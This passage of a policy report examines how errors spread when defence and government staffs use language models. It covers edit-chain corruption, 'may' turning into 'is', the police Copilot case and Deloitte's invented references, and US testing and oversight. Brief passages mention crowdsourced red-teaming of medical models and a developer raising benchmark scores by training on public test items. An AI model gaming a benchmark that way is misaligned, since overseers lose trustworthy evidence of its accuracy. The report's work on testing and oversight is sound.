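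A reviewer can't find an omission by checking each sentence of a summary against the source. If the summary never mentions the bridge, the reviewer will notice only by reading the engineer's whole report or by already knowing that the route crosses a river. Omissions were also far more common than false statements in the mission analyses that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested.

### How many errors survive three reviewers

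The figures in this example are illustrative. A draft has 100 checkable statements, and each has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. On average the draft contains two errors, and the chance that it contains at least one is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87

Three reviewers read the draft in turn, and each independently catches half the errors. An error has a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 chance of getting past all of them. Each statement therefore has a 0.02 × 0.125 = 0.0025 chance of being wrong in the final paper, and the chance that at least one error survives is:

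1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰ = 0.22

Now suppose that the second and third reviewers trust the first and catch only 10 per cent of the errors that reach them. An error gets through with a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405, and each statement has a 0.02 × 0.405 = 0.0081 chance of being wrong at the end:

1 − 0.9919¹⁰⁰ = 0.56

The paper has the same three approvals in both cases. A better first draft would only partly make up for less careful review. If a model halved the error rate to 1 per cent but the later reviewers remained as trusting, the chance of a surviving error would be 33 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the poorer draft with three careful readers.

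The calculation assumes that errors are unrelated. In practice, one wrong river level might make five statements wrong, so errors would be concentrated in fewer papers. The calculation also assumes that reviewers correct what they find without adding mistakes, and it ignores omissions, which are not among the 100 statements.

The most important assumption is that reviewers miss different errors. Suppose instead that every reviewer catches the obvious half of the errors and misses the more plausible half. Each reviewer still catches half, but the second and third find nothing the first missed.

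| Review of the draft | Share of errors that survive | Chance of at least one error in the final paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% |
| Three reviewers, each independently catching half | 12.5% | 22% |
| The first catches half, the others 10% each | 40.5% | 56% |
| Three reviewers who all catch the same half | 50% | 63% |

### What happens to documents that models edit repeatedly

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested how well 19 models preserved documents over a series of edits. The three Microsoft researchers collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, and paired each editing task with its reverse. For example, a model might split a charity's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense and then merge the files in date order. A model that made no errors would return the original document. For each field,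 the researchers wrote a program that scored how much of the content had survived, out of 100.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

GenAI.mil has offered Gemini 3.1 Pro and a version of GPT-5.4. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits, GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7, and most of the drop came in the first 50 edits.

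The decline was less smooth than the averages suggest. The models often completed an edit and its reverse almost perfectly, then lost 10 points or more in a single round. These sudden losses accounted for about 80 per cent of the total damage. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, at least one had occurred in 6.5 per cent of runs after two edits, and in 38.1 per cent after twenty. An officer who finds no errors in the first few edits therefore has only modest grounds for trusting the next ten.

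Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it. Alterations may be harder to spot than deletions, since an altered annex still has the right number of paragraphs. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens but 59.9 on those of about 10,000. Giving four of the models basic tools for reading files and running code lowered their final scores by an average of 6 points, though a better-designed agent might have done well.

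The test was demanding, since few staffs would reorganise a document 20 times without anyone looking at it or returning to the original. Results also varied widely between fields, and most models could edit Python code with almost no loss. Newer models probably score higher, because scores rose rapidly between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, which were 16 months apart.

Models are much better at passing information on unchanged. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) gave models short handover notes containing 12 invented facts, such as a quantity, a deadline or who was responsible for a task. Each model saw only the previous message and had to write out the whole handover again. After six handovers, a strong model had kept at least 97.3 per cent of the facts in every format tested. When told to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly, it kept all of them. A very small model kept between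 61 and 82 per cent.

The two results are compatible because Zeng asked for faithful copying, while Laban and colleagues asked for complex reorganisation. Zeng suggests the same explanation for an earlier study in which accuracy fell from 90.7 to 22.5 per cent over five stages of delegated work. Translation is also demanding. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), texts passed repeatedly through several languages and open models. Even in the set-up where accuracy declined most slowly, the factual score had fallen to 0.075 out of 1 by the tenth round. Staff work includes both kinds of task. Forwarding a warning order is mostly copying, but turning the division's order into a two-page summary means the model must choose what to leave out.

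Accurate copying preserves errors as well as facts. In chains run by the small model, Zeng replaced one person's name with a false one after the third handover. Three handovers later, the false name remained in 83 to 100 per cent of chains, depending on the format. This was not a failure of reasoning, because nothing else in the message could have revealed the correct name, and even a strong model could not have corrected it without seeing the original. The false name did not noticeably damage the facts around it.

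### How "may" becomes "is"

Lost qualifications need a separate test, because a model can preserve every name and number while making a claim sound more certain. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. One radiologist wrote that lung disease might explain something on an X-ray, and Qwen3's version presented the disease as the cause.

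When the models paraphrased scientific findings, they changed the level of certainty in 37.5 to 64 per cent of sentences. For radiology reports, the range was 24 to 38 per cent. Most models were one and a half to two times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. Asking for a newspaper style raised the share of altered sentences to about 75 per cent for two models, partly because they used stronger verbs such as "discovered". A staff officer who asks for a punchy summary might get similar distortion.

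The number of rewrites mattered more for radiology sentences than for scientific findings. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five, while most of the shift in the scientific findings happened in the first paraphrase. Belem and colleagues found that instructions to preserve certainty reduced these shifts but did not eliminate them.

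These figures do not directly measure serious errors in staff papers. Most of the models were small, many of the changes may have been slight, and people disagreed about which of two sentences sounded more certain. Human writers also exaggerate. Earlier research cited in the study found that about 30 per cent of scientific findings became exaggerated in media coverage. Still, a shift toward certainty matters to a headquarters. If an intelligence officer writes that the enemy "may" have moved its reserve, two rewrites could turn that into an assumption on which the whole plan depends.

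### The football match that never took place

In a British police case, a fabricated fact passed through an organisation that plans much as a military staff does. In 2025 West Midlands Police prepared for a match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. A gold commander set the strategy, and a silver commander wrote the tactical plan. The force also advised the city's safety advisory group, which decided on 16 October to bar Maccabi's supporters.

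Guildford (2026), then the chief constable, described how the error spread in a letter to Parliament's Home Affairs Committee. On 5 September the force's intelligence manager asked Microsoft Copilot when Maccabi had last played in the UK, and emailed the result that day to the silver commander, who included it in his plan. The intelligence manager presented it at the first gold meeting on 17 September, and it then went into a paper for the advisory group dated 23 October, seven weeks after the search. The force's football officer had also searched Google, but this did not stop the error.

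The paper said Maccabi's last UK match was against West Ham on 9 November 2023. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told MPs on 1 December that West Ham's match on 9 November was against the Greek club Olympiacos, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Football Policing* (2025). Anyone could have checked this in a minute, but perhaps nobody thought such a small background detail needed checking.

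The normal checks were also incomplete. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, found that some of the contents of the force's paper had bypassed its intelligence structure and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the paper. The silver commander wrote it with approval from the most senior level of the force, and that approval would have given readers outside the police a strong reason to trust it.

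Preventing the error would have taken the force far less time than explaining it. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the chief constable told MPs in December that the reference to the match came from "social media scraping", and in January that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. Three days later he learned that Copilot had been used. The committee accepted that he had not intended to mislead it, but criticised him for failing to investigate. It also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised. Once an answer has passed through an email, a plan and a briefing, a senior officer may have no way of telling that a model produced it.

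The false match probably did not cause the ban. The advisory group decided on 16 October, before it received the written paper, although it met again on 24 October to reconsider. The police relied much more on their account of violence around Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam. The Home Affairs Committee found that some key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, and that senior officers later repeated them. These claims may have mattered more than the false match, but the committee saw the evidence in confidence and did not identify every claim that came from Copilot.

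People made errors too. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the paper and traced only the West Ham match to AI. Another was the claim that 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam. Dutch police told the inspectors that the number was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The paper also described Maccabi supporters throwing members of the public into the river, but Dutch police reported that one Maccabi supporter had been thrown into a canal. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force, leading it to favour information that fitted what it already believed. The force also gave the advisory group much less information about threats to Maccabi's supporters than about threats from them.

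In August 2026 the IOPC, which investigates police misconduct in England and Wales, announced that it was investigating the former chief constable, three officers and a member of staff (IOPC, 2026). It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and then did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer. In September the police inspectorate recommended new guidance under which members of safety advisory groups would declare their use of AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). A declaration would have helped here only if each later author had copied it along with the claim.

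### Deloitte's invented references

In Australia, the consultancy Deloitte introduced errors into a government review during work that seemed purely clerical. The government hired the firm in December 2024 to review the system behind its penalties for jobseekers, and agreed that it could use AI to analyse the system's code. Letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that Deloitte also used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case. The firm later accepted that this had probably contributed to the errors, and that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI.

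The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations could have found the errors before publication. On 1 July 2025, three days before Deloitte delivered the final report, an official sent the firm a list of 12 problems with the footnotes and page numbers, according to emails the department released. Three links led to missing pages, and others contained stray spaces. The official had evidently checked the format of the references with some care, but not whether the works existed.

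A welfare academic noticed the more serious problem of false citations and told a journalist, who contacted the department on 22 August. The report credited the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford with two books she had not written, and cited one of them on five pages. Their titles resembled those of her blog posts. Five days later the journalist sent more examples, including a quotation attributed to a federal judge that did not appear in the court's orders. The report cited paragraphs 25 and 26 as the source, but those paragraphs did not exist.

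Officials then checked each reference. They could not find some of the sources, and other entries had smaller errors. One entry swapped the first names of its authors, Miklos Vasarhelyi and Michael Alles. A person could have made some of these mistakes, and the records do not show which ones came from AI.

Deloitte corrected the report in September and said that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. The department asked the firm to repay the final instalment of A$97,587. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records more corrections in February 2026, so the firm's own review had apparently missed something. Deloitte may be right that most of its recommendations were unaffected, since they also drew on interviews and an analysis of the system. But correcting a footnote does not always restore support for a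 claim. According to the journalist, the report had used an article on welfare conditions to justify a principle of software design.

Neither case is military. A parliamentary inquiry and a freedom of information law made the emails and letters public, and an army's drafts seldom get the same scrutiny. The captains' account of errors at Fort Polk describes no individual case that an outsider could trace.

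Both cases also came to light because an outsider could prove that something did not exist. Burton Crawford knew which books she had written, and West Ham's results were public. If Deloitte's model had instead dropped a condition from an accurate summary, the academic would probably not have noticed. Public scandals therefore overrepresent fabrication relative to other kinds of error.

### When every paper reads alike

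A reviewer also judges a paper by how it is written. An executive officer may know that one captain is always optimistic about road conditions, or may tell from a clumsy paragraph that an artillery officer is writing about fuel. If a model rewrites both officers' paragraphs, the executive officer loses these warnings. In March 2026 Defense One described a paper from the Air Force Research Laboratory which argued that language models reinforce "dominant styles while marginalizing alternative voices and reasoning strategies". Morteza Dehghani, one of its authors, told the publication that this "washes away signals about who the author is".

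*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a research review, links this effect to the way models predict probable text, which favours common expressions and familiar ways of reasoning over rare ones. The review also describes a feedback loop in which people adopt the models' style and make it still more common.

Similar reasoning is a greater threat to review than similar style. If the author and all three reviewers ask a model what is wrong with a plan, they may get much the same list. In the arithmetic above, three reviewers who missed the same errors did no better than one. Using models from different companies might not solve this. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites several studies in which people's writing converged even when they did so. It also cites a finding that students who struggled with writing were more likely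 to adopt a model's text wholesale, while those who had enjoyed writing tended to add their own ideas.

This research mostly covers writing and ideas and does not measure how often two reviewers using models overlook the same mistake, so the extent of the danger to staff review is uncertain. Armies also standardize documents on purpose. A standard order format helps a tired company commander find the timings quickly, and losing the author's voice there does little harm. The loss is more serious in an intelligence assessment or in comments on a draft policy, where the main reason to consult several people is that they may disagree.

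### Models as checkers

Models can also catch errors that people make, such as the overlooked fuel shortage in the staff college's wargame. A model might well have caught a contradiction between the police paper on Maccabi and an earlier message. On 10 October the gold commander wrote to the advisory group that 2,000 Dutch officers were deployed in Amsterdam, but the later paper gave the number as 5,000. A model can quickly compare every number in two documents, which is dull work for a person. Finding the discrepancy would have given someone a reason to telephone Amsterdam, though it would not have established that the true figure was 1,200.

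There is direct evidence that models can detect lost qualifications. To measure changes in certainty, Belem and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini compare each original sentence with its rewritten version, then tested its judgments against those of 129 people. The model's correlation with the group's consensus was 0.47, while the average for individual people was 0.34. Neither correlation is high, but an inexpensive model matched the consensus at least as well as a typical reader did. A headquarters could use such a model to compare each sentence in a summary with the passage it came from and flag places where "may" has become "will".

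Models did worse when they had to judge whole documents. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how similar edited documents were to the originals, but its ratings explained at most 25 per cent of the variation in scores from their specialised programs. A model asked a general question such as "Is this annex consistent with the order?" may therefore miss a changed quantity. Specific questions seem to work better. Zeng had a strong model answer 12 questions about each message, and it could nearly always recover the facts when the message was well written. A staff could ask a model the same questions about the order and the annex, such as which unit guards the bridge and until when, in separate conversations and compare the answers.

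A checklist helps with omissions for the same reason. The model that graded briefs for Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues worked from requirements written by experienced planners. Without them, a model would have to generate its own list of what a good brief should include, and even the best models in that test left out many of the required points.

There is little evidence here on how well a model finds mistakes in its own drafts. It will probably do better on a person's work, because a person and a model are less likely to overlook the same things. Models from two different companies may also be more independent than one model used twice. In every case, the checker needs the original source, not just the summary the author used.

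In the earlier example, with one careful reviewer and two trusting ones, the final paper had a 56 per cent chance of containing an error. A model that independently caught half the remaining errors would reduce that to 33 per cent. But if the careful reviewer relied on the model and came to catch only 10 per cent of errors, like the other two, the chance would be 52 per cent.

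## How defence organisations test and regulate these tools

A headquarters can check its own drafts against their sources, but testing a model for common mistakes before thousands of staff start using it would take less work. American defence guidance calls for this testing and leaves most of it to the office that builds or buys each tool. Congress has ordered a standard for the whole defence department, but the first assessments under it need not be finished until January 2028, more than two years after GenAI.mil opened.

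### The guidance written before GenAI.mil

The Pentagon spent 16 months on studies and experiments before it decided, in December 2024, that it had enough guardrails to adopt generative AI widely, according to Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon domesticated the chatbot* (2024). It gave its advice to the rest of the department in a memo called *Guidelines & Guardrails*. That month, the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) published a toolkit to help project leaders apply the memo, according to its announcement, *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024).

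The toolkit guides a project leader through each stage of a tool's life, from design to use. One part helps users decide whether generative AI suits the job. For example, an office that wants an agent to draft fuel estimates might decide to do the arithmetic in a spreadsheet and use the model only for the covering text. The CDAO also supplemented the tools in its older, general AI toolkit with 33 new ones for risks specific to generative AI.

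Project leaders do most of this work themselves, under what the CDAO calls a "federated approach". They know the task best, but they also want their tool approved, and may settle for a weak test if they have promised a commander an agent on a tight deadline. Johnson (2025), the department's chief of responsible AI, presented a shorter version for rapid deployment, with only the most essential questions. The slogan on his slides was "Build Trust, Drive Adoption, Field First". Busy project leaders are more likely to finish a short list, so the shorter version could do more good than the full one if it keeps the questions about errors.

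The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) requires developers to test tools in a controlled environment and allow for randomness in the tools' answers. For example, if a tool answers a question about a division's order correctly 90 per cent of the time, a tester who asks three times has a 73 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of getting three right answers, and will probably conclude that nothing is wrong.

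The Army also wanted offices to reuse existing models where practical and to rely on accreditation that other organisations had already granted. This avoids repeating months of security work but is less useful for ensuring accuracy, because a model that summarises contracts well for one office may do badly with another's artillery annexes.

The CDAO still offers its toolkit, which it describes as a "minimum viable product" (a first working version), at two cloud-security levels, both for unclassified work. In an official response to government auditors, the Marine Corps complained that responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an account of the audit by the news site Bot Mutiny. This gap could soon matter more because the department plans to put more models on its secret networks, where staffs write many of their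 real operations orders.

Other armed forces have their own rules. Breaking Defense reported that Johnson told a conference his team had worked with NATO on a version of the toolkit that matches the alliance's principles of responsible use. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. Compatible rules would help a multinational headquarters, where a British planner may take over an annex that an American officer drafted with a model.

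The Pentagon's new AI strategy of January 2026 put more weight on speed, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The strategy set new timelines, required the department to become "AI first", and made objectivity a primary criterion for buying models. It also redefined responsible AI to include using models whose suppliers place no extra limits on lawful military uses. The strategy did not repeal the earlier guidance on testing. GAO still describes a 2022 plan as the basis for dividing responsibilities, with the CDAO writing guidance and the armed services and agencies carrying it out.

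### What clinicians found in three models

The best-documented official test of language models on office work comes from military medicine. In the autumn of 2024, over 200 people tried to make three popular models fail, a method called red-teaming. The testers included clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. They tested the models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot. The Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) reports more than 800 findings of potential biases and vulnerabilities.

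Summarising a patient's notes is similar to staff work because both kinds of summary can leave out an important fact, such as an allergy or the river level at which a bridge becomes unsafe. The testers also knew the work, and an experienced nurse will probably notice a missing allergy that a software engineer would overlook.

The total, about four findings per person, is hard to interpret because the official accounts do not give the number of attempts. 800 failures would be a rate of 20 per cent if the testers made 4,000 attempts, but 1 per cent if they made 80,000. The testers were also trying to cause failures, so their failure rate would be higher than the rate in normal use. The accounts do not break the findings down by model or severity, so a hospital could not use them to choose among the three models.

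People also stated the findings with more certainty as they repeated them. The military health service wrote of "potential" vulnerabilities, but CDO Magazine dropped that word from its headline, *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025).

The department also expected the exercise to produce benchmark datasets, or standard sets of test questions, for judging future suppliers and tools. Humane Intelligence ran the exercise with a crowd of testers, and the failures they found could become those questions. The CDAO had paid bounties in an earlier exercise that spring, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. Turning failures into test questions is a good use of red-teaming, because a tester needs to discover only once that a model drops allergies from long notes, and a computer can then check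 every later model for the same fault. But the datasets would need regular additions, because new models will have faults that nobody found in 2024.

The same method would work for staff papers. The CDAO could ask 200 planners, logisticians and clerks to try to make the models on GenAI.mil fail on old exercise documents, and record every attempt as well as every failure.

### The assessments Congress ordered

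The US defence act for fiscal 2026 became law nine days after GenAI.mil opened. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) directs the Pentagon to form a cross-department team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, documentation, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use, so a tool that writes award citations could get a lighter test than one that drafts orders.

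| Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up the team | 1 June 2026 |
| Name organisations to lead on each field of use | 1 January 2027 |
| Finish the framework | 1 June 2027 |
| Assess all major AI systems | 1 January 2028 |

The law explicitly covers office work. To count as "major", a system must have at least 500 users a year and support either military operations, training and planning, or functions such as human resources and administration. It must also be connected to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. GenAI.mil easily has enough users and almost certainly meets the other conditions, because people enter personnel and contract records into it.

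Smaller tools may go unassessed. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) points out that the law leaves it unclear how the department will assess tools with fewer than 500 users. A division's planning agent might have 40 users, but a mistake in the order it drafts could send thousands of soldiers down the wrong road. It is also unclear whether an agent built on GenAI.mil counts as a separate system or as part of the platform.

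Basumallik and colleagues also note that Congress set no minimum level of performance. They find this partly understandable, since a threshold in a statute could quickly go out of date. But it means the department could meet every deadline with an undemanding test. Section 1533 does not include sycophancy, over-reliance or the spread of errors between documents, though the team may add other elements it considers appropriate.

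The head of the CDAO leads the team, and the law also makes that official the lead for business systems that use AI. The same office promotes GenAI.mil. In 2026 it set up a GenAI.mil Task Force whose sole mission is to speed up the use of generative AI, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). The people who run a platform have advantages in testing it, because they can see its records and change it quickly, but they also have a reason to choose questions it will pass. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by asking for the questions and raw scores at the briefings that the law requires after each deadline.

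The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in a subcommittee draft from May 2026, would create a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents across the department. It could help trace errors like those in the British police case if an invented fact in a briefing paper counts as an incident. If the department applies the term only to cyber-attacks and accidents, the programme will miss most staff errors.

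Two other proposals in the draft treat weapons and office tools differently. One would require testing, human involvement and rapid revalidation for AI that materially influences decisions about the use of force. The other would help the CDAO put new models on general-purpose platforms quickly, while providing for security and governance. A tool that drafts operations orders could fall under both, since an order may lead to the use of force, but the department would have to decide when drafting an order materially influences a decision to use force.

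### What auditors have examined

GAO's October 2026 report found that the department's oversight was understaffed. The CDAO had filled only three of its ten authorised responsible AI positions by February 2026, Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation, according to Bot Mutiny.

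The council that coordinates responsible AI work across the department also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit. Four parts of the department told GAO they had run into problems during those months that "would have benefited from collaboration". The Air Force, for instance, struggled to learn what others were doing while it built its own oversight system. The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter, and GAO considers it at risk of lapsing again. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were incomplete. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter and address the staff shortage.

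GAO also surveyed ten services, agencies and commands about one use of AI each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that in four cases respondents said no requirements matched the department's responsible AI principles, and in three they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs. The department had reported 378 uses of AI, and GAO cautions against generalising from these ten to the rest. The ten also included very different systems, such as automatic target recognition and AI agents. Even so, the lack of a monitoring plan is a bad sign for any tool whose supplier may replace its underlying model.

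The Pentagon's inspector general began a related review in June 2026. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) lists the five earlier reports whose recommendations the review will follow up. They cover the CDAO's management of AI, language technology in the intelligence agencies, the Maven system and quantum technology, but not GenAI.mil. The inspector general closed one recommendation in the November 2024 report on the CDAO's management after the CDAO produced a missing implementation plan.

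These audits examine whether an office has a plan, a charter and enough staff. These things matter. An office with three people, for example, cannot test many tools. But an office can have all of them and still approve a model that leaves conditions out of its summaries.

### What military tests score

*MA-Bench*, the test of mission analysis, is the closest thing to a public benchmark for staff papers, and its planners' requirements can be used to detect omissions. The Air Force's trials scored whether a plan was workable. Better-known research has put models in charge of simulated conflicts. *Red Lines and Grey Zones* (2025), for example, scored the legality of the targets models chose, and other researchers have counted how often models escalate a crisis.

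Researchers have understandable reasons to choose such dramatic decisions. Bombing a hospital is clearly harmful, and a tester can score it from one line of output, whereas a wrong date in an annex does harm only if somebody acts on it. But far more staff will ask a model to check an annex than to choose a target, and a model that behaves well in a simulated war may still get the date wrong.

Some instructors want to use wargames to test tools as well as students. Wilcox and Pfaff, who found that Donovan could not calculate movement times, planned a spring 2026 strategic wargame for a new American headquarters. The game would also establish standards for evaluating generative AI. Wargames have the advantage that officers use the tool under pressure and for their own purposes. But each game takes a week or more and happens once, so a fault that appears in one game may be due to chance.

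The table compares the main American tests and rules.

| Test or rule | Who tests, and when | Tasks | Accuracy | Sycophancy | Over-reliance | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI Toolkit | Project teams, from design to use | Whatever the tool is for | Depends on the team | Depends on the team | Depends on the team | Depends on the team |
| Medical red team | Clinicians and analysts, before adoption | Summaries of notes, medical chatbot | Faults listed, no rate published | No result published | No result published | No result published |
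| Section 1533 | The department, by January 2028 | Major systems, including office tools | Performance standards required | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| *MA-Bench* | Outside researchers, after release | Mission analysis | Scored | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| War College wargames | Instructors, during exercises | Operational planning | Faults noted | Not measured | One case described | Not measured |

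Accuracy gets the most attention partly because it is the easiest to measure. A tester needs only some documents and an answer key. Sycophancy is only slightly harder to measure, since the tester can run the same questions again with a general's mistaken opinion added. Over-reliance is much harder because the test requires officers who do not know which advice is wrong. To measure error propagation, several officers have to pass documents to one another for a day or more, and somebody has to trace each planted mistake.

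The Pentagon has an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, that tests major weapons under realistic conditions with the troops who will use them. A similar test of a staff tool would give a brigade headquarters a real planning problem, a model and a deadline, then count the errors in the signed order. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) could do part of this, since it publishes software and frameworks for testing AI, but its software can test only the model, so it would miss errors in how the brigade's staff use it.

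### Retesting a model that keeps changing

A test result applies only to the version tested. If each of GenAI.mil's three suppliers replaced its model every four months, testers would have nine new versions to assess each year, about one every six weeks. A thorough trial with a brigade staff could take longer than that to organise.

New versions are usually better on average, but they can still make mistakes that the old version did not. Suppose testers give the old and new versions the same 200 questions about staff papers. The old version gets 20 wrong and the new one 14, so the score rises from 90 to 93 per cent. If the two versions have only five of these errors in common, the new version has corrected 15 mistakes and introduced nine. Staff who had learned to double-check the old version's weak points may not think to look for the new mistakes.

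A test that detects this can be quick, because a computer can put the same questions to each new version overnight. The number of questions depends on how rare an error the testers want to rule out. If a model had a true error rate of 1 per cent, its chance of answering 300 independent questions without a mistake would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

A perfect score on 300 questions is good evidence that the error rate on questions of that kind is below 1 per cent. To show that it is below 0.1 per cent, testers would need about 3,000 questions. They should also keep some questions secret. *MA-Bench* is public, so a developer could train a model on it, deliberately or by accident, and raise the score without making the model any better at analysing a real mission.

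Agents make retesting harder because each combines someone's instructions with a model that may change. The CDAO could not retest all of the more than 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil, but it knows how often people run each one. It could require the creators of the most-used agents to supply 20 questions with known answers, run these after every model change, and warn users if the score fell.

People's behaviour probably changes more slowly than the models do, so trials of over-reliance could take place once a year, and again whenever a tool starts to present its answers very differently. Section 1533 allows such a schedule, because the framework must set periods for validating models. The section does not expressly require a new assessment each time a supplier replaces a model.

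Contracts also affect whether problems found in testing get fixed, as the War College found when the funding for Donovan did not cover fixes. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommends that agencies collect and apply lessons from earlier AI purchases. Two such lessons would be to pay for fixes in the original contract and to require suppliers to give notice before they replace a model.

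### Releasing quickly or testing first

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in his January 2026 strategy memo, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In June the president ordered him in a memorandum to revise purchasing rules within 120 days so that the department could bring in the most advanced models quickly. That deadline fell in early October, about eight months before the assessment framework is due.

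Not all officials see testing as an obstacle. When the CDAO launched its toolkit, Radha Plumb, then its head, argued that the department could adopt AI faster if its people trusted the tools. In May 2026 another CDAO official, Andrew Mapes, said that placing the office under the Pentagon's technology chief had created an opportunity "to move much more quickly", according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Some analysts had warned that the change could sideline the office.

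When GenAI.mil opened to some three million people, DefenseScoop reported that users and experts worried about data leaks, adversaries who might corrupt a model's training data, and an apparent lack of rigorous training and evaluation before the launch. The department did test security, and ChatGPT Mil reached users only after what Defense One called months of such testing. But security testing does not prevent a model from inventing a paragraph of a regulation.

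Testing can also do harm by delaying a better model. Suppose a headquarters drafts 1,000 papers a month, 4 per cent of drafts from its current model contain a serious error, and a new version would halve that rate. Holding back the new version for a three-month test would result in 1,000 × 3 × 0.02 = 60 extra drafts with serious errors, compared with about five for a one-week test.

Now suppose that the new version has a hidden fault, such as confusing gallons with litres, that spoils 10 per cent of drafts, and that the headquarters would take a month to notice. Releasing it untested would produce 60 more flawed drafts than keeping the old version. If *p* is the chance of such a fault and the test always finds it, the one-week test is worthwhile when:

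60 × *p* > 5 × (1 − *p*)

This holds when *p* is above about 8 per cent, or above 50 per cent for the three-month test. The figures are invented, but the general result is plausible for routine papers. A short automatic test before release is usually worth the wait, while long trials with staff do more good after release, when people already have the better model. For a tool that drafts combat orders, one undetected error can do far more harm than a few days of delay, so a longer test would be easier to justify.

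Hegseth's argument is strongest for work that people can easily correct, such as a first draft of an award citation. And some staff would turn to less secure commercial chatbots if the department made them wait. But neither point justifies skipping a test that takes one night.

The GenAI.mil Task Force could help with testing after release. It has already placed technical experts in units, including the 82nd Airborne Division and XVIII Airborne Corps, to fit AI into their work. If these experts, who work alongside the people who find the errors, also recorded each error with the model version and source document, the CDAO would have realistic questions for its next test.

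### Scope, data and the people using the tool

CSET offers commanders a simple scheme for judging AI decision-support systems by their scope, their data, and how people work with them. CSET designed it for operational decisions, but it also suits an agent that drafts a brigade's fuel estimates.

Scope covers what the tool is for and where it will fail. AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data, so an agent that works well for peacetime exercises may underestimate how much fuel is needed in combat. CSET also separates predictions based on physical laws from those that depend on human behaviour. Given the right consumption rate, the agent can calculate how much fuel a truck needs to drive 100 kilometres, but no amount of data will let it predict with certainty whether the enemy will destroy a bridge. This part of the scheme is hard to apply to a general-purpose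 chatbot, because nobody has defined its scope and users may ask it both kinds of question in one prompt.

The second part concerns whether the data can support the conclusion. Commanders struggle to get accurate information on their own forces and the enemy's, and deception or sensor placement can skew it. If only the northern battalions have reported their fuel, the agent may treat their consumption as normal for the whole brigade. Data on war is also scarce, so a model has few real examples of how much fuel a modern brigade burns in a long battle. An experienced logistician who knows why the southern battalions have not reported may estimate fuel use better than the agent, even with less information.

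The third part treats the officer and the model as one system, including the biases that experiments have measured in people, so a commander can't approve a model without considering who will use it. The same model might be safe with a logistician who recalculates the main figures but unsafe with an artillery officer working to a ten-minute deadline.

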